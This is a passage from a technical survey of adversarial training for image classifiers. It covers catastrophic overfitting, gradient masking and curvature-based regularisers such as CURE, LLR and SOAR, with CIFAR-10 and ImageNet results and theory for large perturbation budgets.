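Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the perturbations more varied, since FGSM alone uses only the corners of the box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training a network on PGD perturbations forced into the corners. It reached 50.64% robust accuracy, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so training does not need perturbations from the interior.

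They propose instead that the random start works by making the perturbation shorter. They prove that its root-mean-square length is at most

$$\sqrt d\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

At the recommended step size, this length is $0.89\,\varepsilon\sqrt d$, equivalent to moving every pixel by about 7/255 when the budget is 8/255. A shorter perturbation reduces the error of the linear approximation. If the shorter length explains the benefit of the random start, plain FGSM with a step of 7/255 should do about as well. With early stopping, it reached 45.35%, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for plain FGSM at 8/255.

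Perturbation length can't fully explain collapse. N-FGSM, a later variant, adds noise of up to twice the budget, takes a full step and doesn't clip the result. Its typical change per pixel is about 1.5 times $\varepsilon$, yet it avoids collapse at budgets where the shorter randomly started attack fails. Teymourian and colleagues raise this objection and attribute N-FGSM's success to variation in perturbation size, which makes it harder for the network to overfit to one distance. The corner experiment doesn't contradict them, because a multi-step attack already searches for high-loss points and doesn't depend on variation to find them.

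### What comes first

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, links the collapse to abnormal adversarial examples, which are training examples on which the attack lowers the loss instead of raising it. Lin argues that these examples conflict with the purpose of adversarial training, that training on them further distorts the decision boundary, and that suppressing them can prevent the collapse.

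In the quadratic approximation, an example is abnormal if $C<-2\|g\|_1/\varepsilon$, meaning that negative curvature more than cancels the first-order increase in loss. Abnormal examples are therefore an extreme case of lost linearity. A penalty on them also penalises this curvature, so its success cannot show whether the abnormal examples or the loss of linearity causes the collapse.

In a run that Teymourian and colleagues tracked batch by batch, gradient alignment began to fall around batch 3,775, and single-step and PGD accuracy visibly diverged around batch 3,825. The share of abnormal examples increased only after that. This order suggests that the loss of linearity comes first and abnormal examples are a later symptom, although they may still worsen the distortion once they appear.

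### Does the perturbation become a signal?

Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern planted in training data so that a model gives a particular answer whenever the pattern appears. They suggest that the single-step perturbation comes to carry information about the correct class, and that the network responds to this information through one set of features and to the image itself through another. Lin later gave a related explanation based on "pseudo-robust shortcuts" that bypass genuine robustness.

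This would explain why collapsed networks can classify attacked images as well as clean ones or better. Zhao and colleagues also tested the idea by adding a loss term that favors perturbations that differ from the running average of perturbation directions for their class. Randomly started single-step training at 16/255 ended with zero accuracy under ten-step PGD without the term, but was stable and ended at 33.99% with it.

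The result is suggestive, but the evidence is mixed. The added term depends on the network only through the sign of a gradient, and the sign function has zero derivative almost everywhere, so its effect must depend on how the code handles that derivative. Zhao and colleagues also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in single-step training than in PGD training, the opposite of what one would expect if the network relied on a common pattern for each class. They suggest that PGD finds more meaningful directions, which are more alike within a class.

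Their second intervention penalizes weights whose magnitude is far from their layer's average, as some were in collapsed networks. This penalty prevented the collapse in all three runs at 16/255, while an ordinary $\ell_2$ penalty did not. But Pan's measurements at 8/255 suggest that the damage is not confined to a few weights. Restoring the most changed parts of a collapsed network to their earlier values raised robust accuracy from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. A ResNet doesn't seem to have a single filter responsible for the collapse, as the four-filter network did.

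### Does the training loss register the change?

Pan's explanation conflicts with the idea that bending lowers the training loss. Pan kept an exponential moving average of past weights, and this averaged network held 44–46% accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout the collapse. Pan then moved along a straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones, recomputing the single-step attack at each point. For pairs from after the collapse, robust accuracy fell by 69–77% along this line, but the training loss changed by at most 7.5% and was no lower at the collapsed weights.

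Pan concludes from this that the network drifted rather than finding a better minimum. The drift was in a direction that barely affects the training loss, so training did little to correct it.

The measurement is valuable, but it doesn't rule out that collapse lowers the loss. The line starts at the averaged weights, and averaging often lowers the loss too. The collapsed weights could therefore have a lower loss than the individual weights just before them, even if they do no better than the average. A 7.5% change is also larger than it sounds. Pan's protocol smooths the labels, spreading 40% of the target probability evenly over the ten classes. If the measured loss includes this smoothing, it can't fall below about 1.44, while a uniform guess gives a loss of 2.30. At a loss of 1.9, a 7.5% change would then be nearly a third of the remaining possible improvement.

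Pan's remedy gives another reason for doubt. It resets the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls more than eight points below its best. Pan applied it to a single-step method with extra terms that keep the outputs on clean and attacked images close. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets, and none did with them. The runs with resets averaged 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack, but four runs are too few to rule out a substantial failure rate.

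The resets did not stop plain single-step training from collapsing. Pan attributes this to a persistent bias in the drift, which eventually shifts the average too. Weights wandering at random across a flat region would not be expected to show such a bias, so something in plain single-step training seems to push them steadily towards the collapse. One possible cause is the reward for making the loss more curved.

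### From 4/255 to 16/255

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, uses the quadratic expansion to choose the step size. When $C$ is negative, the loss along the attack direction peaks at $t=\|g\|_1/|C|$. Training already backpropagates from the loss on the attacked input, and continuing to the pixels gives the input gradient there. Comparing it with the gradient at the original input gives an estimate of $C$ with almost no extra computation. SORA averages these estimates over recent batches, uses the average to set a maximum step, and draws each pixel's step at random between zero and that maximum.

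They trained it on CIFAR-10 at four budgets, as well as N-FGSM and two other single-step methods, MultiGrad and ATAS. MultiGrad computes gradients at three noisy copies of each image and changes only the pixels where all three gradients have the same sign. ATAS gives each image its own step size, which is smaller for images with larger gradients. Each cell shows clean accuracy followed by accuracy under ten-step PGD at the training budget, in per cent.

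| Method | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAS | 90.63 / 61.53 | 87.25 / 41.91 | 86.89 / 12.08 | 83.89 / 8.86 |
| MultiGrad | 87.56 / 66.49 | 80.62 / 43.33 | 73.50 / 36.65 | 74.87 / 0.00 |
| N-FGSM | 87.40 / 66.44 | 79.05 / 48.73 | 69.36 / 37.54 | 61.20 / 29.23 |
| SORA | 87.85 / 66.86 | 79.90 / 48.64 | 72.18 / 37.32 | 67.66 / 27.12 |

At 4/255, the last three methods are within half a point of each other on both measures. MultiGrad collapses at 16/255. ATAS fails at 12/255 and above. Its robust accuracy varies widely between runs (a standard deviation of 9.6 points at 12/255), so probably only some runs collapsed.

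High clean accuracy at a large budget is a useful warning sign that the network may have stopped learning from the attack. For methods that don't collapse, clean accuracy falls steadily as the budget grows, by about 26 points for N-FGSM and 20 for SORA. For MultiGrad, it rises slightly between 12/255 and 16/255, as robust accuracy disappears. Pan's run had the same combination.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, SORA almost always used its maximum step, so its adaptive step does not explain why it avoids collapse there. The estimate of $C$ mattered more on PathMNIST, where removing it lowered accuracy under PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

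### Why a small gradient can mislead

Gradient masking lets a collapsed network resist weak gradient attacks without being robust, because its gradients are uninformative. During Pan's collapse, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while a ten-step attack broke the network. Each of the three steps was 2/255, so the attack could move a pixel at most 6/255 from its starting value. It may have stopped at a distance where a collapsed network is accurate.

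Even ten-step PGD can greatly overstate robustness. After one of the networks that Zhao and colleagues trained at 16/255 collapsed, its accuracy was 80.03% under the single-step attack, 11.40% under ten-step PGD, 3.74% under 50-step PGD and 0.08% under AutoAttack. On PathMNIST, N-FGSM scored 18.84% under ten-step PGD and 1.90% under AutoAttack, which is a reason to treat the robust accuracies in the budget comparison as upper estimates.

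The input-gradient norm is a weaker test than any of these attacks because it describes the loss only at the clean image. It can also be small because the network is confident. In logistic regression, multiplying all the weights by five makes the loss gradient more than 500 times smaller for an example with a margin of 2, but the decision boundary doesn't move and the same perturbation still fools the classifier.

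Pan describes a similar effect in deep networks. If the scores saturate, the right class is far ahead of the others around an image and the loss there is nearly flat. An attack of a few steps then makes little progress, but a longer one can still reach the decision boundary. Measuring linearity directly is a better check, though not a perfect one. In one of Pan's collapsed runs, the cosine between single-step and PGD directions stayed at 0.85 on the validation images, and accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed at 59%. On the test images, accuracy was 25.6% under 50-step PGD and 7.6% under AutoAttack. Pan thinks the network had memorised the validation images, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that they were held out of training.

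## Penalties that add the second-order term

Single-step training can lower its loss by curving the loss surface, and a gradient-norm penalty doesn't measure that curvature. Several methods therefore also control curvature, without forming the input Hessian $H$, which has more than nine million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. The most convincing gains come from a method that searches the whole perturbation budget for places where the loss isn't linear. Training with a second-order bound computed near the data point did well against PGD but failed badly against AutoAttack.

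### Adversarial training flattens the loss

In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) measured how adversarial training changes the loss around an image. They fine-tuned normally trained ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples, for 20 epochs on CIFAR-10 or 10 epochs on SVHN, and compared the eigenvalues of $H$ at 100 test images before and after. Fine-tuning made the eigenvalues much smaller.

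They needed only products of $H$ with a vector $z$, which two gradients give approximately:

$$Hz \approx \frac{\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)}{h}$$

As in the finite-difference gradient penalty, a finite step $h$ also picks up ReLUs that switch nearby.

When the loss is flatter, a single-step attack lowers accuracy nearly as much as a multi-step one. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning to flatten the loss, it kept 61.0% and 56.9%.

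The flattening depends on the training attack. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, trained wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with different numbers of PGD steps and measured the largest gap between the loss and its linear expansion within the budget. With one or two steps, the gap was around 10 and the networks had no robustness to a strong attack. With four or more, the gap was around 0.1 and robust accuracy was about 46%.

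To relate curvature to robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues bound the distance to the nearest error. Suppose the loss is exactly quadratic, must rise by $c$ before the network makes a mistake, and has largest curvature eigenvalue $\nu>0$ with eigenvector $u$. The shortest $\ell_2$ perturbation $r^*$ that causes an error then satisfies

$$\rho(\|g\|) \le \|r^*\| \le \rho(|g\cdot u|), \qquad \rho(a)=\frac{\sqrt{a^2+2\nu c}-a}{\nu}$$

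Both bounds fall as $\nu$ grows. With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$, the nearest error is at distance 1 without curvature, but could be as close as 0.5 if $\nu=4$. The bounds coincide when the gradient points along $u$. On CIFAR-10, the average cosine between the gradient and $u$ was 0.43 before fine-tuning and 0.90 after. In the example with $\nu=4$, these cosines put the nearest error between 0.50 and 0.61 before fine-tuning and between 0.50 and 0.52 after.

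### Penalising the change in the gradient

Flatness might only be a by-product of adversarial training, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained for it directly. Their method, CURE (curvature regularisation), adds to the clean loss a multiple of

$$\|\nabla_x L(x+hz)-\nabla_x L(x)\|_2^2, \qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(g)}{\|\mathrm{sign}(g)\|_2}$$

This is approximately $h^2\|Hz\|^2$. Averaging $\|Hz\|^2$ over random Gaussian directions would give the sum of the squared eigenvalues, but only a few eigenvalues are large, so they use one direction that is likely to have high curvature. Pointing $z$ along the gradient itself gave almost identical results. In that case $z$ is $n$, the gradient's direction, and

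$$\|Hn\|^2 = (n^\top Hn)^2+\|g\|^2\|b\|^2$$

where $b$ is the sideways bend of the worst $\ell_2$ perturbation. CURE therefore penalises both the curvature term in the attacked loss and the tilt that a single-step attack misses. Because of the squares, it also penalises downward curvature, which the finite-difference gradient penalty rewards.

The CURE penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack, and was applied for only 20 epochs to networks that had already been trained normally. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CURE reached 36.3% accuracy with ResNet-18 and 41.4% with a wide ResNet, while adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%. The CURE paper calls these results comparable, but adversarial training was ahead by 7.4 and 4.4 points.

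CURE predates AutoAttack, so its original evaluation used other attacks to check for gradient masking. The wide network kept 41.1% accuracy under 100-step PGD and 44.5% under SPSA, which estimates gradients from loss values alone. Qin and colleagues later tested CURE with a stronger, multi-targeted attack, which runs a separate attack towards each wrong class and counts the image as broken if any of them succeeds. AutoAttack also includes targeted attacks, so this is a reasonable stand-in. The published CURE network kept 37.57% accuracy, and a version that Qin and colleagues retrained with a smooth activation kept 45.43%. Most of CURE's gain therefore seems to be real.

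It is less clear how far from the image CURE samples the gradient. The step length is $h=1.5$, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say applies to pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over 3,072 values, that step moves each one by 0.03 of a grey level, about one three-hundredth of the attack budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same $h$ would move each value by 6.9/255, nearly the full budget. They chose a finite step to capture larger-scale changes in the gradient, which fits the 0-to-1 scale better. CURE measures purely local curvature if they used the 0-to-255 scale, but samples the gradient near the edge of the budget if they used the 0-to-1 scale.

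### Why a straighter loss is also less steep

CURE's penalty contains no gradient norm, so a perfectly linear loss with an enormous slope would incur no penalty. GradAlign has the same gap and does not produce robustness without training on attacks. CURE does, and Qin and colleagues prove a result that helps to explain why. Let $\gamma$ be the largest gap between the loss and its linear expansion within the budget,

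$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|L(x+\delta)-L(x)-g\cdot\delta\big|$$

and let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. For cross-entropy, every permitted perturbation satisfies

$$|g\cdot\delta| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{p}\,(\gamma+e)}$$

where $e$ is the size of the error from approximating the loss with a quadratic whose curvature comes only from the cross-entropy. If $p=0.9$, $\gamma=0.01$ and $e$ is negligible, the linear term can raise the loss by at most 0.15.

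The bound works because cross-entropy curves as the scores change. If a perturbation changes the scores a lot, the loss can stay close to linear only if the network assigns nearly all the probability to one class along the whole path. This exception matters because a confident network can have almost no curvature at the image itself and still be easy to fool a little further away.

### Searching for the worst departure from linearity

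Local linearity regularisation (LLR), the method that Qin and colleagues propose, largely closes this loophole by looking for the worst gap anywhere within the budget. The objective is

$$L(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|g\cdot\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}|$$

where $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$ is the perturbation with the largest gap. (The quantity $\gamma$ is close to Finlay and Oberman's $\omega$, but also counts places where the loss falls below the line.) The search starts at a random point and takes a few gradient steps, so it never needs $H$.

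In the earlier logistic example, an attack reduces the margin from 10 to $-2$ and raises the loss to 2.13, while the second-order expansion at the clean input estimates a loss of 0.004. Here $\gamma$ is also about 2.13, so the LLR penalty includes the increase that the expansion misses.

The objective relies on the fact that no permitted perturbation changes the loss by more than $|g\cdot\delta|+\gamma$. But LLR penalises the slope only along $\delta_{\mathrm{LLR}}$, which need not be the direction in which the slope changes the loss most. Penalising the worst case of both terms would require $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$. In practice the slope term seems to matter less than the search. A CIFAR-10 network trained with two search steps and no slope term ($\mu=0$) kept 44.50% accuracy under the paper's strongest attack, while two-step adversarial training kept none. The slope term did help on ImageNet.

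The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for wide ResNets that Qin and colleagues trained with softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. TRADES is a form of adversarial training that penalises the difference between a model's outputs on clean and attacked images. The untargeted attack maximises the gap between the correct class and the wrong class that currently scores highest.

| Training | Clean | Untargeted | Multi-targeted |
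|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.11 | 53.96 | 48.79 |
| TRADES | 87.40 | 50.46 | 49.48 |
| CURE | 84.31 | 47.28 | 45.43 |
| LLR | 86.83 | 52.99 | 51.13 |

Under the stronger attack, adversarial training loses 5.2 points and falls behind TRADES and LLR, while LLR loses only 1.9 and moves into first place. LLR's small drop is good evidence that its robustness does not come from gradient masking, although it can't replace a test with AutoAttack. A deeper network trained with LLR reached 52.81%.

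On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-152 trained with LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under the untargeted attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its clean accuracy was also higher (72.7% against 69.2%). These accuracies were measured on 1,000 images. On 128 TPU cores, training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training. LLR used two search steps and adversarial training used 30, so the time saving would be much smaller against the three-step adversarial training used in the ImageNet comparisons of gradient penalties.

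At 16/255, LLR has to keep the loss nearly linear over a budget four times as large. This much stricter requirement lowered clean accuracy without making the network more robust. LLR needed ten search steps, its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, and its accuracy under attack was 6.1%. An adversarially trained network had 64.1% clean accuracy and 6.3% under attack.

Ma and colleagues report that they could not reproduce the results of either CURE or LLR, and that another group had failed to reproduce LLR's. The evidence for CURE is stronger because Qin and colleagues did get it to work, but their check isn't fully independent, since Alhussein Fawzi co-wrote both their paper and the CURE paper.

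### A second-order bound that AutoAttack breaks

SOAR, the regulariser that Ma and colleagues developed, starts from the full second-order expansion. They collect the gradient and curvature in one matrix,

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}H & g\\ g^\top & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

so that the expanded loss at $x+\delta$ is $L+\tfrac12\delta'^\top B\delta'-\tfrac12$, where $\delta'$ is $\delta$ with a 1 appended. Maximising this over the corners of an $\ell_\infty$ box is NP-hard, so they enclose the box in an $\ell_2$ ball of radius $\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$ and give the bound

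$$L(x)+\frac{d\varepsilon^2+1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\|Bz\|_2-\frac12$$

with $z$ a random Gaussian vector. One difference of gradients along $z$, with a step of 0.01, gives the part of $Bz$ that involves $H$, and a single random vector is enough in practice.

The stated bound is not quite right because Ma and colleagues equate $\mathbb{E}\|Bz\|$ with the Frobenius norm of $B$ (the root of the sum of its squared entries), which is larger. For a completely flat loss on CIFAR-10, the stated bound is below the true loss at any budget under about 2.3/255. Using the root mean square of $\|Bz\|$ repairs the bound but leaves it loose. For the same flat loss at 8/255, the repaired bound exceeds the true value by 1.5.

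A more serious difficulty is choosing where to evaluate $B$, because its gradient and curvature entries nearly vanish at images the network classifies confidently and correctly. Ma and colleagues tried three evaluation points on CIFAR-10 with a small ResNet-10. They tested each network at a budget of 8/255, using 20-step PGD on its own gradients and attacks transferred from an undefended network.

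| Where training evaluates the penalty | Clean | PGD on own gradients | Transferred PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 91.73 | 89.24 | 2.86 |
| Random point nearby | 91.70 | 90.82 | 9.16 |
| Single-step attack | 87.95 | 56.06 | 79.25 |

The first two networks have almost no real robustness. Their average confidence on test images was above 99.9%, which leaves PGD with hardly any gradient to follow. So the second-order term helped only at a point chosen by an attack, not at the clean image or a random nearby point.

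That last version uses half the budget for the attack and half for the penalty. It evaluates the ordinary loss at the attacked point, so it includes single-step adversarial training at 4/255. Training on these smaller attacks without the penalty would show how much of the result comes from the attacks alone.

Most of the remaining gain then disappears under AutoAttack. One of its four attacks, targeted APGD-DLR, maximises differences between scores instead of the cross-entropy. The table compares SOAR with its first-order counterpart, which penalises $\varepsilon\|g\|_1$ and also evaluates the penalty at a single-step attack. All the networks are ResNet-10s.

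| Training | Clean | PGD-20, 8/255 | APGD-DLR, 8/255 | APGD-DLR, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step adversarial | 80.64 | 42.86 | 38.99 | 60.11 |
| First-order penalty | 65.84 | 32.28 | 27.56 | 46.91 |
| SOAR | 87.95 | 56.06 | 18.25 | 52.64 |

At 8/255, SOAR ranks first under PGD but last under APGD-DLR. At 4/255, it beats the first-order penalty but trails adversarial training. Its lead over the first-order penalty may reflect its higher clean accuracy, because only 60% of its correct predictions remain correct under attack, compared with 71% for the first-order network.

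Ma and colleagues suggest that SOAR overfits to attacks on the cross-entropy, that it partly masks gradients, and that the expansion is accurate only at smaller budgets. The evidence for masking is strong. Square Attack, AutoAttack's gradient-free search, cut SOAR's accuracy to 35.94%, compared with 56.06% under PGD, whereas it was weaker than PGD against the adversarially trained network. SOAR's average confidence was also about 98%, compared with 70% after adversarial training. Ma and colleagues fairly point out that if the defence relied only on masking, its accuracy would have fallen to zero.

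SOAR is also slow to train. An epoch on a wide ResNet took 26.5 minutes, compared with 19 for ten-step adversarial training, even though SOAR takes only three forward and four backward passes instead of eleven of each.

### A bound in the scores instead of the pixels

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, avoid expanding the network at all. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of output scores and $\Delta=f(x+\delta)-f(x)$ the change that an attack causes. As a function of the scores, cross-entropy is convex and no eigenvalue of its second-derivative matrix exceeds $\tfrac12$. Taylor's theorem in the scores then gives

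$$L(x+\delta)\le L(x)+\Delta\cdot(q-y)+\tfrac14\|\Delta\|_2^2$$

where $q$ is the vector of predicted probabilities on the clean image and $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Training first runs any existing attack to find $\delta$, then minimises the right-hand side instead of the attacked loss. It needs neither $H$ nor double backpropagation, only the scores on the clean and attacked images.

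The constant $\tfrac14$ is based on the largest curvature that cross-entropy can have, so the bound doesn't vanish when the network is confident. In the logistic example, suppose the attack lowers the correct score by 6 and raises the wrong one by 6. The true loss is then 2.13, the second-order estimate is 0.004, and the bound is 18. The second-order estimate is far too low, but the bound is far too high, which pushes training hard towards robustness and can reduce clean accuracy. To limit this, You and Lee also tried a schedule that gradually replaces the bound with the ordinary attacked loss.

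The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 for ResNet-18 networks trained either without the bound or with it applied throughout. The attack is AutoAttack at 8/255. FGSM-PGI starts each attack from a perturbation stored in an earlier epoch, and ELLE-A is a later local-linearity penalty designed to need less computation.

| Base method | Clean | AutoAttack | Clean, with bound | AutoAttack, with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
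| Random start, one step | 84.32 | 43.34 | 71.13 | 38.48 |
| ELLE-A | 82.14 | 43.52 | 77.60 | 45.51 |
| N-FGSM | 81.21 | 45.17 | 80.76 | 47.00 |
| GradAlign | 82.93 | 45.75 | 79.75 | 47.33 |
| FGSM-PGI | 81.48 | 48.41 | 80.45 | 48.35 |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.53 | 48.33 | 80.24 | 49.91 |

AutoAttack confirmed a gain of 1.6 to 2 points in four of the six cases. FGSM-PGI gained about half a point under ten-step PGD but nothing under AutoAttack. With the randomly started attack, the bound made both accuracies much worse. You and Lee attribute this to poor perturbations, because the bound then smooths the loss around points that are of little use for training. The bound increases training time modestly, from 0.58 to 0.70 hours for N-FGSM and from 2.34 to 2.64 hours for ten-step PGD.

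They also found that the bound lowered the largest eigenvalue of $H$ on test images. But the objective does not contain $H$, and both added terms are zero unless training evaluates the network at an attacked image. The gain therefore comes from a stricter loss on attacked images and provides little support for a second-order expansion in the input. TRADES, which also compares outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 50.16% in the same tests without the bound, but took 3.50 hours to train.

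### Multi-step training as a singular-value penalty

The last term of that bound is the squared distance that an attack moves the scores. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, study training against an attacker who maximises such a distance, and arrive at a different penalty from the gradient norm. Let $J$ be the Jacobian of the network, the matrix of derivatives of its scores with respect to the input. If no ReLU switches within the budget, the scores change by exactly $J\delta$, so the attacker's maximum is

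$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|J\delta\|_q=\varepsilon\,\|J\|_{p,q}$$

where the operator norm $\|J\|_{p,q}$ is the most that $J$ can stretch an input of size one. For $p=q=2$, it is the largest singular value of $J$.

Their theorem equates two training procedures. One is adversarial training with a multi-step $\ell_p$ attack on the $\ell_q$ distance between clean and attacked scores. The other is ordinary training plus a penalty on $\|J\|_{p,q}$ at each image, computed by the power method, which multiplies a vector repeatedly by a matrix and rescales it. The theorem requires that

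- the whole budget lies in a region where no ReLU switches;
- the attack's step size tends to infinity, so that each step, after projection, forgets the previous perturbation;
- $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or $\infty$.

When $p=q=2$, the gradient of $\|J\delta\|$ with respect to $\delta$ is proportional to $J^\top J\delta$. A very large step followed by projection therefore replaces $\delta$ with $J^\top J\delta$, rescaled to the budget, which is one iteration of the power method. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $q=2$, computing the operator norm is NP-hard, so both procedures may fail to reach it, even though the theorem guarantees that they match.

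A single gradient step does not generally find the top singular direction. For cross-entropy, the step points along $J^\top(q-y)$, where $q$ again denotes the predicted probabilities, so the loss fixes the direction in score space. Suppose $J$ has singular values 2 and 1, and $q-y$ lies mostly along the weaker direction, with components in the ratio 0.1 to 0.995. The step's cosine with the top singular direction is then 0.20. Each further round multiplies the components by 4 and 1, so the cosine rises to 0.63 after one more round and 0.95 after two. Roth and colleagues conclude that this is why gradient penalties and single-step training protect poorly against iterative attacks.

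The conclusion is broader than the theorem, which covers attacks on score distances but not on cross-entropy. At a small enough budget, the worst perturbation for cross-entropy under an $\ell_2$ attack is along the input gradient, whatever the singular values are. If the top singular direction raises every score equally, moving along it doesn't even change the predicted probabilities. The argument is stronger at larger budgets, where $q-y$ changes during the attack and multi-step perturbations turn towards directions of high curvature.

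In their CIFAR-10 experiments, they chose the penalty's weight so that clean accuracy equalled that of adversarial training. The two procedures then gave nearly the same accuracy under ten-step attacks of increasing size, both for a seven-layer network and for a wide ResNet. Perturbations from iterative attacks aligned strongly with the top singular directions, and both kinds of training reduced the large singular values. The more common approach of penalising the largest singular value of each weight matrix separately had almost no effect on the singular values at the images, because it constrains the network just as much where there is no data.

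Ten-step attacks don't show how robust these networks would be under AutoAttack. The penalty also saves no computation, since the power method needs about as many passes as the attack it replaces. Roth and colleagues say it is slightly more stable to compute the penalty as $\|f(x+\varepsilon v)-f(x)\|_2^2$, where $v$ is the top singular direction, but this again requires evaluating the network away from the data point.

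These networks do not strictly meet the requirement that no ReLU switches within the budget, but both procedures bring them closer to it. After training, $J$ stayed approximately constant over the whole training budget. The regions in which the same ReLUs stay active had grown around test images but were unchanged around random inputs far from the data.

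## Budgets too large for any local expansion

A gradient or curvature penalty depends on the loss near a training image. Once the attack budget approaches the distance between classes, the outcome depends on which other classes the attack can reach, and this can't be determined from derivatives at the image. At such budgets, multi-step adversarial training can require contradictory predictions from a network, which may then do best by predicting nearly the same thing for every input.

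### Two classes on a line

Put one training point at $-1$ with label 0 and another at $+1$ with label 1. Suppose a classifier's score is $-10$ everywhere to the left of $-0.1$ and $+10$ everywhere to the right of $0.1$, with a smooth rise in between. The logistic loss at both points is 0.000045, and all its derivatives there are zero, so a Taylor expansion of any order predicts that an attack achieves nothing. At a budget of 0.5 this is exactly right. At a budget of 1.5 the attacker can carry each point to the other side and raise its loss to 10. (PGD started at the training points would miss this attack, since it has no gradient to follow.)

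No other classifier does well at that budget either. Once the budget exceeds 1, the attacker can bring both points to $x=0$, where the score has a single value $s$. The average of the two losses there is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mathrm{softplus}(s)+\mathrm{softplus}(-s)\big)\;\ge\;\ln 2\approx0.69$$

with equality only at $s=0$. A score of zero everywhere reaches this bound, so adversarial training does best by ignoring the input. Linear models also do this above a threshold budget, but here the classifier can be any function, so more capacity would not help. The gradient-norm penalty still prefers the steep classifier, at every budget.

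### Boundary length in place of a gradient norm

The 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is an even simpler case. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so a gradient-norm penalty on it does nothing. Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021), in *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, nevertheless find an exact penalty. Let $A$ be the set of inputs that a classifier labels 1, and let $A^c$ be the rest. At any budget, and for any way of measuring distance, the error rate under attack is the clean error rate plus $\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)$, where

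$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon(A)=w_0\,\rho_0\{x\in A^c:\mathrm{dist}(x,A)<\varepsilon\}+w_1\,\rho_1\{x\in A:\mathrm{dist}(x,A^c)<\varepsilon\}$$

Here $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of the two classes, and $\rho_0$ and $\rho_1$ are their distributions. The right-hand side is the share of the data that the classifier gets right but an attacker can make it get wrong, because it lies within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary. Bungert and colleagues call $\mathrm{Per}_\varepsilon$ a nonlocal perimeter because it measures a strip around the boundary, not just the boundary.

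If the data density is smooth and the budget is small, the strip's probability mass is about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the boundary, weighted by the density along it. This is of order $\varepsilon$, like the gradient-norm penalty. Suppose the classifier outputs a number $u(x)$ between 0 and 1 and the loss is $|u-y|$. The adversarial penalty is then the perimeter of the set where $u\ge t$, averaged over all thresholds $t$ from 0 to 1. As the budget goes to zero, this average tends to $\mathbb{E}\|\nabla u\|_*$, the ordinary gradient-norm penalty for that loss. So at small budgets, penalising the gradient norm amounts to shortening the boundary at every threshold at once.

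In *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022), the limit is worked out more carefully.

 

*Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* proves that, under certain conditions, adversarial training with a vanishing budget selects a classifier with the smallest perimeter among those with the lowest clean error. Similarly, in linear regression, a tiny budget selects the minimum-norm solution among those that fit the data perfectly.

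At large budgets, the error rate under attack depends more on the strip of points within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary than on the boundary itself. Suppose a classifier predicts 1 in an isolated region where every point is within $\varepsilon$ of the edge. An attacker can already flip every correct prediction inside the region and in a ring around it, so changing the prediction inside the region to match its surroundings never raises the error rate under attack. As the budget grows, adversarial training can remove larger regions, until a constant prediction is best.

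Suppose class 0 is spread evenly between $-1$ and 0, and class 1 between 0 and 1. A boundary at zero has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ under attack. A constant prediction has no boundary to attack and always has an error rate of one half, so it is better once the budget passes 0.5. With only the two training points at $-1$ and $+1$, the error rate of the boundary at zero jumps from 0 to 1 when the budget reaches 1, because both points come within reach of the boundary at once. Bungert and colleagues show that no classifier has an error rate below one half for budgets between 1 and 2.

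These results allow any set $A$, whether or not a network could represent it, and they describe the optimum, not what gradient descent finds. They still show that adversarial training penalizes a decision boundary that passes close to the training images. A gradient penalty can miss such a boundary because a confident network can have almost no gradient at those images.

### When the attack changes the right answer

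A version of this conflict arises in image classification at budgets well below those that could turn one training image into another. In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) show a CIFAR-10 frog that looks partly like a deer after an attack at 16/255. Standard adversarial training still requires the model to label it "frog". A person would not notice the changes at 8/255 but would label many attacked images differently at 32/255, so the researchers consider robustness at 32/255 practically irrelevant.

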